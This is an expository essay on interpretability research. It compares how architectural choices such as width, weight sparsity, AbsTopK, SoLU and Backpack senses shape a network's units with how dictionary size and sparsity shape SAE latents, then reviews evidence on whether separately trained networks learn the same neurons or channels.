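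Neither the designer nor the analyst chooses directions in a way that matters, because training finds them. An SAE also has free matrices on both sides of an elementwise function, so if an analyst rotated the axes of its hidden layer along with the sparsity penalty, the matrices would absorb the rotation and the latents would respond to the same inputs as before. The designer and the analyst both choose the number of directions, the function that acts along them, and how sparse the result must be.

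Weight sparsity is a real choice because it limits how the weights can compensate for a rotation. Multiplying a 2-by-2 identity matrix by a 45-degree rotation increases the number of nonzero weights from two to four. If a designer rotates the nonlinearity but still counts zeros along the old axes, the weights can no longer compensate without exceeding the sparsity limit. If the designer counts zeros along the new axes instead, the rotation is again only a relabelling.

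Sparsity can therefore create a basis where the architecture has none. This matters for the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, whose circuits use residual and attention channels as units alongside neurons. Without the sparsity constraints, the nonlinearity would still act at each feed-forward neuron, but only the optimiser's effects, if any, would distinguish a residual or value channel from its rotations. The relocation objection is therefore stronger against the channels than against the neurons, since the channels' status as units comes mostly from a constraint the designer added.

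## Do width and sparsity constraints do the work of dictionary size and sparsity penalty?

An experimenter can test the relocation objection by varying one setting at a time and checking whether width and sparsity constraints affect a network's units in the same way that dictionary size and the sparsity penalty affect an SAE's latents. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI varied several of these settings in their weight-sparse transformers.

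### How training makes the weights sparse

The models follow the design of GPT-2 and learn to predict the next token of Python code. Most have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels. At each training step, the AdamW optimizer first updates all the weights. The training code then keeps the same fraction of entries in every weight matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix had only the entries 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7 and could keep two, they would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. Gradients are still computed for the zeroed weights, and a zeroed weight returns if a later update makes its absolute value larger than that of a kept weight.

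The number of nonzero weights, written $L_0$, starts at its maximum and falls linearly to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Gao and colleagues found that this gradual decline helps training substantially. The constraint also covers biases and token embeddings, so a designer can widen the model without adding nonzero weights.

Activations are also sparse, though much less so. The AbsTopK function keeps the quarter with the largest absolute values at every point where the model has units. The table lists the main settings and what Gao and colleagues say about each.

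| Setting | Value | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | About 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models | Fewer weights give smaller circuits and worse predictions |
| Nonzero activations | About 1 in 4 | Some sparsity helps, too much hurts |
| Attention head size | 16 channels in most experiments | Heads seem more monosemantic, but the model runs less efficiently |
| Normaliser | RMSNorm | Zero has a special meaning in the residual stream |
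| Bigram table | One dense matrix | Sparse weights need not memorise which token tends to follow which |
| Minimum connections | 4 nonzero weights per neuron or attention channel | Fewer dead neurons, but worse predictions |
| Position embeddings | None in most experiments | Roughly neutral for predictions |

The choice of RMSNorm over LayerNorm is easy to justify because RMSNorm keeps inactive channels at zero, as a normaliser should if a person is going to read the channels one at a time. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the channels, so it turns the vector $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ into about $(1.73, -0.58, -0.58, -0.58)$. RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square, which gives $(2, 0, 0, 0)$.

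For each current token, the bigram table adds a fixed score to every possible next token, so no neuron has to learn that one token usually follows another. Neither dictionary size nor a sparsity penalty reduces what the model has to learn in this way.

The reasons behind the settings vary in quality, which suggests that designers can be as haphazard as analysts. Gao and colleagues tested many of the settings by changing one at a time, but their case for small attention heads is anecdotal. They aren't sure they would use the minimum of four weights again, since it may keep irrelevant neurons alive. They also found a bug that made embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training, but left it in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse.

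The optimiser's settings also matter, because Adam can make individual residual channels special in ordinary transformers. Gao and colleagues set Adam's constant $\epsilon$ to 0.1, far above the usual $10^{-8}$, which should weaken this effect. The channels in their models are therefore more likely to be special because of the rule that zeroes weights, though the experiments do not separate the two causes.

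### What sparsity and width did to the circuits

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it, and they used the average number of connections in these circuits as their measure. At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head uses the two to copy the right type to the end of the string.

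With the total number of weights fixed, lowering $L_0$ made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Raising the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ in an SAE similarly gives a sparser description and a worse reconstruction. In both cases, someone has to choose how to trade accuracy against simplicity, and neither the text nor the task determines the choice.

Widening the model at a fixed $L_0$ improved both the circuits and the predictions. If 8,000 nonzero weights lead into 1,000 neurons, each neuron has eight on average, but with 2,000 neurons it has four. The wider model therefore has simpler connections, yet it can express more because it has more places to put the same number of weights. Similarly, the reconstruction error of Leask and colleagues' SAEs fell each time the dictionary was enlarged. Neither setting has an obvious best value below the largest that the designer's or analyst's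 resources allow. A designer who stops at 2,048 channels has probably reached that limit, and needn't have a view about how many units the model should have.

Activation sparsity is the setting most like the $k$ of a TopK SAE. A moderate amount improved the trade-off between the quality of a model's circuits and the quality of its predictions. With more than that, models were worse on both counts than models trained with other settings. The experiments therefore narrow the choice, but the right amount depends on how sparse the weights are. Sparser weights alone made residual stream activity sparser, and they let the models keep more activations without becoming polysemantic.

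How sparse the weights should be also depends on what "interpretable" means. In one test, Gao and colleagues replaced the activation of every unit in a circuit with one of two fixed values, "low" or "high". If the circuit still works, a reader has to explain only when each unit is on, not how strongly. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, although the results were noisy, and they had larger circuits. A designer who wants small circuits would therefore choose a lower $L_0$ than one who wants on-off units. Longer training involved a similar trade-off, because it improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

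*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* provides separate evidence that the constraint makes a model easier to read. It tests whether a single nonzero weight has a short description. For each weight, a language model writes small Python functions that pick out the places in a text where the weight matters. A weight passes if restoring it only at those places recovers at least 75% of its effect and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. When the test used fresh text and required consistent results, 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed in a sparse model trained on short stories, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15% passed. Most nonzero weights therefore failed even in the sparse models.

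Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining polysemantic units might disappear if their models, which have thousands of channels, were closer in width to typical SAEs, which have millions of latents. They also consider that a little superposition may be useful to a model at any width. If the first guess is right, a readable network may need about as many units as the dictionary it was meant to replace.

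### Matching settings, different units

The parallel is closest in *Sparse Transformer*, whose feed-forward layers have almost the same form as a TopK SAE:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)).$$

Each layer has $256M$ neurons, where $M$ is a multiplier that the designer picks, and at most $K$ of them are active for each token. Anton Korznikov and his co-authors trained 35 of these models on children's stories, one for each combination of seven widths and five sparsity levels (including no limit). The loss on new text roughly followed

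$$\mathcal{L}(M,K) = 1.696\; M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}.$$

According to this formula, a designer who cuts the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 can make up for it by widening the layers about 2.3 times. Many combinations of width and sparsity therefore give equally good predictions.

Designers have to choose a point on the curve by some criterion other than performance. The main model has $M = 32$ and $K = 8$ because this was the sparsest setting with few dead neurons (ones that almost never activated). In this model, 3.5% of neurons were dead, compared with 22.9% when the layers were twice as wide. During training, the code also reset neurons that had stopped responding. Both the definition of a dead neuron and the resetting come from standard SAE practice, so in this case the designers chose their settings much as an analyst would.

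Sparsity did more than width to make the neurons readable. A language model described 100 randomly chosen neurons based on the texts that activated them most, then used the descriptions to predict whether other texts would activate them. Its predictions were correct 86.6% of the time for the main model, compared with 50% by chance. Without the TopK limit, accuracy was 66.7% at the same width and 56.5% in the narrowest model.

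The evidence so far favours the objection, but the next experiment counts against it. The researchers trained an SAE on the output of one layer, with as many units as the layer (8,192) and the same number active (8). By construction, every output of the layer is a sum of at most eight vectors from a list of 8,192, one for each neuron. The SAE could have learned exactly this list, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest SAE direction was only 0.465. Variants of the SAE did no better than 0.469.

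The analyst's settings therefore matched the designer's exactly, yet the units still differed. An SAE can rebuild a layer's output from directions that the layer never uses. This weakens the idea that an architectural basis is just a dictionary whose size and sparsity were chosen by the designer instead of the analyst. The evidence comes from one layer of a very small model, and better SAE training might remove the difference.

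An experiment in *Sparse Transformer* also supports the objector. A dense layer with 1,024 neurons learned to imitate the outputs of the sparse layer with 8,192 fairly well, with a normalised squared error of 0.078. However, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical dense neuron responded to. One dense neuron responded to parts of the body, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. Nearly the same function can therefore have readable or unreadable units, depending on width and sparsity. The two sets of units are still related, since a dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it combined, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled neurons.

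### Earlier designs

Designers met these problems before anyone trained weight-sparse transformers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons readable by changing only the nonlinearity. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each entry of a vector by its softmax:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The fraction is close to 1 for an entry much larger than the rest, and small when several entries are similarly large. For example, the vector $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ hardly changes, while $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature spread over many neurons therefore loses most of its strength, unlike one that lies along a single neuron.

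On its own, SoLU made models perform as if they were 30% to 50% smaller, but adding a LayerNorm directly after it removed this loss in performance. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 600 neurons, without knowing which model it came from, looking for one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They found one for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models with up to 40 layers, compared with 35% in ordinary models. With 64 layers, the gap narrowed to 42% versus 33%.

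LayerNorm undoes some of what SoLU does. SoLU turns $(4, 4, 0, 0)$ into about $(1.96, 1.96, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ into about $(0.37, 0.37, 0, 0)$. LayerNorm then turns both into $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, so a pattern that looks negligible to someone reading the neurons can reach the next layer at full strength. Elhage and colleagues suspected that features not aligned with neurons passed through the models this way. In an informal, unblinded check, one of them sorted about a thousand texts that activated a neuron for the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with either word. The team also later grew more pessimistic about its main measure, because a neuron with one clear meaning when strongly active can have others when weakly active.

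SoLU therefore hid some features instead of removing them. An SAE with too strong a penalty also misses features, but the missed features add to its reconstruction error, which the analyst can measure. A SoLU model has no comparable error to measure. Later designs such as AbsTopK and TopK set the smaller activations to exactly zero, so no normaliser can amplify them again.

SoLU also involves a design choice that doesn't affect what the model computes. LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of its input, so the sum in SoLU's denominator has no effect, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the model would behave identically with $x_i e^{x_i}$ in place of SoLU. But the neurons would look different to someone interpreting them. For example, with SoLU, the first neuron's activation is stronger on the vector $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ than on $(2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0)$ (1.42 against 0.81), while with $x_i e^{x_i}$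 it is weaker (14.8 against 30.5). Someone who labels neurons by their strongest activations could therefore give this one two different labels. Appealing to what the model computes would not settle which label is right, since both versions compute effectively the same thing.

In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), the designer sets the number of units directly. A Backpack has $k$ "sense vectors" for every word in its vocabulary, which ideally capture different aspects of how the word is used. To represent a text up to position $i$, the model adds up the sense vectors of its words:

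$$o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell.$$

$C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of word $x_j$, and the weight $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ depends on the context. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) notes that these weights are never negative. Every word gets the same number of senses, however many meanings it has.

Small Backpacks with 1, 4, 16 and 64 senses per word reached perplexities of 38.6, 29.3, 26.0 and 24.1. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. One sense is clearly too few, but above that, as with SAE dictionaries, the improvements get smaller and there is no natural place to stop.

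Later work shows that the number of senses a model needs also depends on how it combines them. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) tests a version in which the weights can be negative as well as positive. On a small artificial task with six tokens and one sense per token, the original design got stuck at a squared error of 0.275 because its weights could not be negative, while the new one reached zero to numerical precision.

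There is also evidence that neurons split as models grow, much as latents do in larger SAEs. Elhage and colleagues noticed that a small model had one neuron for hexadecimal numbers where a larger model had several, each for a particular hexadecimal character. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of scale more systematically. They measured how well one or a few neurons could predict whether a text had some feature, in tests covering more than 100 features and seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

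According to He's (2023) summary of the results, some features split into finer ones as models grew, others gained a dedicated neuron, and many stayed the same or appeared more or less at random. This mix of outcomes weakens the support for the objection. The comparison also does not isolate width, because large models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. A cleaner test would match neurons across the 35 models of *Sparse Transformer*, which are public and share a random seed and data order.

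### Two dogs and a cat

A small example shows how width and dictionary size can give the same list of units and still differ in what they do. Suppose a network sees the words "Labrador", "poodle" and "cat" and has to produce a pair of numbers for each:

- Labrador: $(1, 0.2)$
- poodle: $(1, -0.2)$
- cat: $(-1, 0)$

The first number separates dogs from cats, and the second separates the breeds. The network has one hidden layer. On each input, exactly one hidden unit is active, with the value 1, so the network outputs that unit's outgoing weights.

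With a width of 2, two of the animals must share a unit, and the best output for a shared unit is the average of the two targets. If the dogs share a unit, the output is $(1, 0)$ for both, and the total squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. If the Labrador shares with the cat, the output is $(0, 0.1)$ and the error is 2.02. The best network of width 2 therefore has one unit for "dog" and one for "cat". With a width of 3, the "dog" unit splits into "Labrador" and "poodle", so each animal has its own unit and the error is zero.

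Suppose a finished model represents the three animals by these same vectors in one of its layers. An analyst trains an SAE on that layer, with one latent active at a time and always at the value 1. A dictionary of size 2 gives "dog" and "cat" with an error of 0.08, and a dictionary of size 3 gives "Labrador", "poodle" and "cat" with no error. If we look only at the list of units, width and dictionary size have exactly the same effect.

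The SAE of size 2 misses a distinction between dog breeds that the underlying model makes. The model's second coordinate is still 0.2 for a Labrador and −0.2 for a poodle, so a later layer can multiply it by 5 and treat the two breeds in opposite ways. In the network of width 2, the hidden layer is identical for the two breeds, so no later layer can distinguish them. "Dog" is therefore a complete description of what the unit responds to.

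An experimenter could detect this difference by replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The model would then start to confuse Labradors with poodles, which the network of width 2 already does.

Real transformers are less strict than the example in three ways. Information about breeds can bypass a narrow feed-forward layer through the residual stream. Units can take more than two values. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, a single channel has different strengths outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Several units can also be active at once. Choosing 8 neurons out of 8,192, as in a layer of *Sparse Transformer*, allows about $5 \times 10^{26}$ combinations.

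Width therefore limits how many distinctions can have their own unit, which is a much weaker constraint than limiting how many the network can make. A network might represent a poodle with its own neuron or with one neuron for "dog" and another for "curly". The objector is right that width can affect which of these the network learns, just as dictionary size can determine whether an SAE has a latent for "blue square". But whichever one it learns is a fact about how that network represents poodles, and a reader can be wrong about it.

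### How far the comparison holds

The parallel is closest on how finely the units divide things up. In both an SAE and a readable network, adding units usually makes them more specific, and there is no obvious size at which this stops. Sparsity also involves a trade-off in both cases, but it is harder to justify a choice of sparsity than a choice of width or dictionary size. More width generally helped in the experiments, so a designer can use as much as the budget allows. No such rule settles $L_0$, because the best value for circuit size is not the best value for on-off units.

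The parallel is weaker because a poor width makes the network itself worse at predicting text, whereas a poor dictionary size does not affect the underlying model's performance. The designer therefore has evidence that the analyst lacks. This evidence rules out many settings, but *Sparse Transformer* shows a curve of equally good models, so it does not determine a single best setting.

Weight sparsity has no counterpart in an ordinary SAE, whose sparsity penalty does not limit the number of connections, so both of its matrices can be completely dense. In Gao and colleagues' models, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many of them. This constraint is a large part of why the circuits are small, and neither dictionary size nor $\lambda$ has a similar effect.

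The designer has more to choose than the analyst does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists training with sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention as separate methods. A designer has to decide which of these to make sparse before deciding how sparse to make them. The better defence of the architectural route is that these decisions change the network, and the reader can then study the resulting network. It would be wrong to defend the route by claiming that it involves fewer decisions.

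### When a sparse model explains a dense one

That defence only works if the sparse network is the one people want to understand, and usually it isn't. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. In his AI Alignment Forum summary, Leo Gao writes that the method will probably never be used to train frontier models directly. Gao and colleagues mainly hope to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

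Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before each attention and feed-forward layer. An encoder applies a linear map and AbsTopK to turn dense activations into sparse ones, and a linear decoder turns the sparse activations back into dense ones. They observe that each bridge is therefore an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual activations.

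Training rewards the bridges for translating accurately in both directions. It also runs hybrid models, which start in one network and cross a bridge into the other. The hybrids have to make nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

In a first test, the researchers found a channel in the sparse model that tracked the type of quotation mark. They gave both models a string that opened with a double mark, set the channel as if the mark had been single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and come from two hand-picked channels in models with four layers.

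The relocation objection applies almost unchanged when a bridge connects a sparse model to a dense one. The sparse model's width is then the size of a dictionary for the dense model, and AbsTopK sets how many latents are active. The dense model is the one that needs explaining, but it does not compute with these units. A designer who built a wider sparse model could get a different list of units for the same dense model without changing the dense model's behavior.

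A bridge still has less freedom than an ordinary SAE. Its latents must reconstruct the dense activations at each layer, and the sparse model must also be able to compute them from the previous layer's latents. There is some evidence that a requirement like this helps. *Sparse Transformer* compares SAEs with transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input and so have to imitate the layer's computation. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the layer's true neurons, against 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder came closer to the units the layer uses, but the match was far from exact even with the right dictionary size and sparsity.

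## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same units?

A designer can fix the width, the nonlinearity and the sparsity constraint and still not know which neurons training will produce, because it starts from random weights. Two runs with the same settings may predict equally well using different neurons. If repeated runs produce the same neurons, the task and the data must largely determine the units. Otherwise, the units remain undetermined even after the designer has made every choice.

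A unit can recur across training runs without being interpretable, since a polysemantic neuron could appear in every run. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) therefore ask separately whether an axis recurs in independently trained systems and whether it lines up with something interpretable. They use the same procedure to answer both questions.

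### Matching units by their responses

An analyst can compare the decoder directions of two SAEs trained on the same layer because both write to the same space. Two separately trained networks have no common space, so channel 5 in one doesn't correspond to channel 5 in the other, and the layers may even differ in width. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and compare how their units respond.

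De Varda and colleagues' matching score takes a source model $X$ and a target model $Y$ and works as follows:

1. Run both models on the same sentences and record each unit's activation on each sentence.
2. Using 60% of the sentences, find for each unit of $Y$ the unit of $X$ whose activations correlate with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively. Several units of $Y$ may share a partner.
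3. Using a different 20% of the sentences, compute the correlation of each pair again. Flip its sign if the first correlation was negative.
4. Average these correlations over all the units of $Y$.

If $i(j)$ is the partner of unit $j$, $\sigma_j$ is the sign of their first correlation $\rho$, and $Y$ has $d_Y$ units, the score is

$$s(X,Y) = \frac{1}{d_Y}\sum_{j=1}^{d_Y} \sigma_j\,\rho\bigl(X_{i(j)}^{\text{test}},\, Y_j^{\text{test}}\bigr).$$

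The score is hard to interpret on its own because, if two models represent similar information, almost any direction in one will correlate somewhat with some unit of the other. De Varda and colleagues therefore rotate $X$ at random and compute the score again. A rotation preserves the distance between every pair of sentences, so the rotated model holds the same information, but each new axis is a mixture of the old units. If the model's own axes (its native axes) were arbitrary, they would match $Y$ no better on average than the rotated ones do. De Varda and colleagues also search for the rotation with the highest score, using the last 20% of the sentences to decide when to stop. The result estimates how well any set of perpendicular axes could match $Y$.

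A two-unit example shows how the three values relate. Suppose the inputs vary in two uncorrelated ways, $a$ and $b$, each with variance 1. One network's units are $a$ and $b$. The other network's axes are tilted by 20 degrees, so its units are $0.94a + 0.34b$ and $-0.34a + 0.94b$. Each has a correlation of 0.94 with its counterpart in the first network. Rotating the first network's axes by a random angle gives an average score of 0.90, and rotating them by exactly 20 degrees gives a score of 1. The native axes therefore match better than chance, even though the two networks have no unit in common.

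The example also shows that a score of 0.90 can be no evidence that two networks share units. In two dimensions, every direction is within 45 degrees of some axis, so even arbitrary axes match well. Arbitrary axes score much lower in a layer with hundreds of units, but still not zero, so the useful measure is the difference between the native score and the rotated one.

### Image classifiers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random weights. The classifiers' accuracies ranged only from 58.65% to 58.84% on a task with 1,000 categories. They then correlated the units of one network with those of another over the whole validation set.

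They paired the units by matching, which gives each unit its own partner, and by semi-matching, which lets several units share a partner, as in de Varda and colleagues' score. Under semi-matching, the best pairs in the first layer had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. The other convolutional layers showed a similar spread. So some units recurred almost exactly, while others had no close counterpart in the second network.

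The two methods chose the same partner for most units, but where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units to cover the same subspace. If one network has six units for human faces and the other five, one-to-one matching must pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit. They conclude that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the axes inside them. Gerasimov and colleagues later found much the same for unstable SAE latents.

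In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether separately trained networks would learn the same units if they were wide enough to have room for every useful one. SAE researchers had a similar hope for large dictionaries. The study used ResNet20, a small image classifier, at widths up to 32 times the original. It paired neurons one to one between networks and measured how closely the pairs agreed, where a value near 1 would mean that the networks had the same neurons in a different order. Agreement stayed almost constant as width increased, and it was far from 1.

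This was surprising because earlier work had seemed to show that separately trained wide networks were the same up to the order of their neurons. If one reorders the neurons of one wide network to match another and averages their weights, the averaged network often performs nearly as well as the originals. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also harms performance less at larger widths without any reordering, even when one of the two networks is random. Averaging in another network's weights acts as a kind of noise, which wide networks tolerate.

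Brown and colleagues also compared pairs of untrained networks. These matched more closely than trained pairs at every width except the narrowest, so in these experiments training made the wider networks less alike. As width grows towards infinity, two untrained layers come to contain the same neurons, because each holds practically every neuron that random initialisation could produce. Neurons in a wide layer can therefore have close matches in another network before either is trained.

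A network needs axes suited to its nonlinearity, but many different sets of axes can give the same accuracy. Brown and colleagues took a trained classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the values entering a layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones, but the network did not recover. When they repeated this layer by layer, the damage was about as bad as if they had never trained the frozen layers. The result agrees with Godfrey and colleagues' experiment on ReLU's symmetries.

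Brown and colleagues trained one model, copied its first few blocks into a second model, froze the copies, and trained the rest of the second model from new random weights. Copying two blocks was enough to significantly raise agreement between the two models' later layers, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. This is useful for a designer who wants the same units in every version of a model, but it isn't evidence that the task requires those units, because the copied blocks carry over whatever axes the first run found.

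Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, reached a more favourable conclusion, partly with the same ResNet20 design. They first dealt with a flaw in semi-matching. Suppose networks $X$ and $Y$ have three units each, none of $X$'s units correlates with any of $Y$'s, and a third network, $Z$, consists of copies of all six. Semi-matching gives $X$ and $Y$ a similarity of 0 to each other but gives each a similarity of 1 to $Z$, so a wide network can look similar to networks that don't resemble each other.

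Soft matching makes every unit count. Each unit of $X$ has a weight of $1/N_x$ to divide among the units of $Z$, where $N_x$ is the number of units in $X$, and each unit of $Z$ must receive $1/N_z$ in total. The score is the highest weighted sum of correlations that such a division allows:

$$s(X,Z) = \max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\rho(X_i, Z_j).$$

In the example, each unit of $X$ has a weight of $\tfrac13$, but its copy in $Z$ can take only $\tfrac16$. The other $\tfrac16$ has to go to a unit that came from $Y$, where the correlation is 0. The total is $3 \times \tfrac16 = 0.5$, which seems right for a network that shares half of its units with $X$.

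Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's axes, from no rotation to a fully random one, and used this score to measure the match with a second network at each step. Agreement fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened in both early and late layers, for networks with different seeds, for two different architectures, and for networks trained on two different sets of images. Khosla and Williams describe the bases of networks with different seeds as "similar (though obviously not identical)".

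The two studies measure agreement against different standards, so their seemingly conflicting results can both be right. Brown and colleagues asked whether trained networks come close to having the same neurons, and whether they agree more than untrained ones. Khosla and Williams asked whether the native axes agree more than random mixtures of the same activity. For the same pair of networks, the answer can be no to the first study's questions and yes to the second's, as it is for the tilted axes in the example above.

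Later work extends the rotation result beyond image classifiers. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report consistent axes across artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, across individual brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. De Varda and colleagues, who take their matching score from the paper's 2026 journal version, add that the native axes came much closer to the best rotation for vision and hearing than in language models.

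### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the test to 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Most were transformers, including several versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. Three were versions of Mamba, which processes text without attention. The inputs were 627 ordinary sentences, and the units were residual channels, with activations averaged over the words of each sentence. The researchers left out the first token of every sentence, and the last one when it was punctuation, because these had enormous activations that inflated the results.

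They compared one model, Pythia-160M, with each of the others and with a copy of itself trained from a different seed. The average matching score was 0.27 for the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive in all 12 pairs. Every pair includes Pythia-160M, so the 12 results are not fully independent.

The same procedure works with other targets. De Varda and colleagues replaced the second language model with brain scans of people reading the sentences, and then with linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The table shows how much better the native axes did than random rotations.

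| Target | Native score minus rotated score | Cases where native did better |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain scans, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain scans, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct category ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
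| Ratings of words on six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of words on emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The consistency makes it hard to argue that residual channels are completely arbitrary. However, reading single channels will reveal only slightly more than reading random directions. A correlation of 0.27 means that a channel and its partner share about 7% of their variance, and most of that agreement remains after a random rotation.

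The average also doesn't show how agreement is distributed across channels. Suppose 3% of channels had a partner with a correlation of 0.95 and the other 97% did no better than rotated axes, at 0.25. The average would be $0.03 \times 0.95 + 0.97 \times 0.25 \approx 0.271$, close to the observed value. It could be the same if every channel did slightly better than rotated axes. Li and colleagues found correlations ranging from near 1 to 0.3, which makes an uneven distribution plausible, at least for image classifiers. The distribution matters to anyone who wants to use channels as units, because labelling them would be worthwhile if a few matched reliably but not if all of them matched only slightly better than rotated axes.

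The best rotation outperformed the native axes in every comparison for all 12 models, and by a large margin when the target was another model or a linguistic property. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes partially canonical. They use "canonical" more loosely than Leask and colleagues do, because they don't require the list of units to be complete or its members to be atomic.

This margin is less damaging for linguistic properties than it seems. De Varda and colleagues found that a single rotation could suit all 16 feature tasks, with average scores between about 0.58 and 0.78 for the five kinds of feature. But those tasks involve only 23 targets, and even the smallest models have hundreds of channels. A search over rotations can give almost every target its own axis, so the result mainly shows that the information is there in some direction. When the target is another language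 model, the rotation has to suit hundreds of units at once, so the shortfall there is better evidence that the two models represent similar things along different axes.

De Varda and colleagues followed Pythia models of five sizes through training to find out when the preference appears. At each of 29 points, they compared two models of the same size that differed in their random seed and data order. Before training, the native axes had an average advantage of 0.003, not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end it was 0.014, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.018. The advantage grew in all five sizes, mostly late in training, and was still growing at the last checkpoint.

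The timing fits the earlier evidence that Adam makes residual channels special during training. But Adam can explain only part of the result, because it does not ensure that two models represent the same information on their special axes. De Varda and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a residual channel may take on the responses of a few feed-forward neurons if it receives most of its input from them, and that those neurons may themselves recur across models.

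### Why neurons might have to agree

There is a mathematical reason to expect the same feed-forward neurons to recur across separately trained networks. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) starts from the idea that a hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, so networks that solve it are more likely to be alike. It calls two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns the activity of one into that of the other, and strongly aligned if each unit of one is a multiple of a unit of the other.

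Weak alignment normally says nothing about single units, since a rotation is a linear map. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the two kinds coincide if the networks are weakly aligned both before a nonlinearity and at the next layer. The argument for ReLU rests on the bend in the function at zero:

- Each unit in network A computes a number $z$, which ReLU sets to zero if it is negative. The next layer's response therefore bends at the inputs where $z = 0$.
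- The next layers of A and B differ only by a linear map and a constant. Such a map can tilt or stretch the response, but it cannot remove the bend or move it to other inputs. So B's next layer bends at the same inputs.
- B's next layer can bend only where one of B's own units crosses zero. B must therefore have a unit that is zero exactly where A's unit is.
- The two layers are weakly aligned before the ReLU, so B's unit is a linear function of A's activity, plus a constant. Two such functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other.

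In the tilted example, the first network's unit $a$ bends the response along the line $a = 0$. The second network's units bend it along $0.94a + 0.34b = 0$ and a perpendicular line. If the later layers use all four units, no linear map can turn one network's units into the other's.

The argument applies only to units that the task uses, meaning that some inputs fall on each side of the unit's zero point and the next layer reads its output. Let $m$ be the smallest number of used units with which a network of this kind could reach a given loss, and let $d$ be the layer's width. Under exact weak alignment, at least a fraction $m/d$ of A's units have an exact partner in B. For example, if $m = 60$ and $d = 100$, at least 60% of A's units have one. A second theorem covers networks that are only approximately aligned.

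Under this result, the guarantee depends on the layer's width. If a designer doubles the layer to 200 neurons and the task still needs only 60, the guarantee falls to 30%, because the spare units can differ between networks. Yamins and Nayebi expect $m/d$ to be moderate or high in real networks because larger language models keep predicting better and so presumably use their extra capacity. That is a reasonable guess, but they have not measured $m/d$, and they say that estimating it would need experiments such as pruning or retraining at restricted widths.

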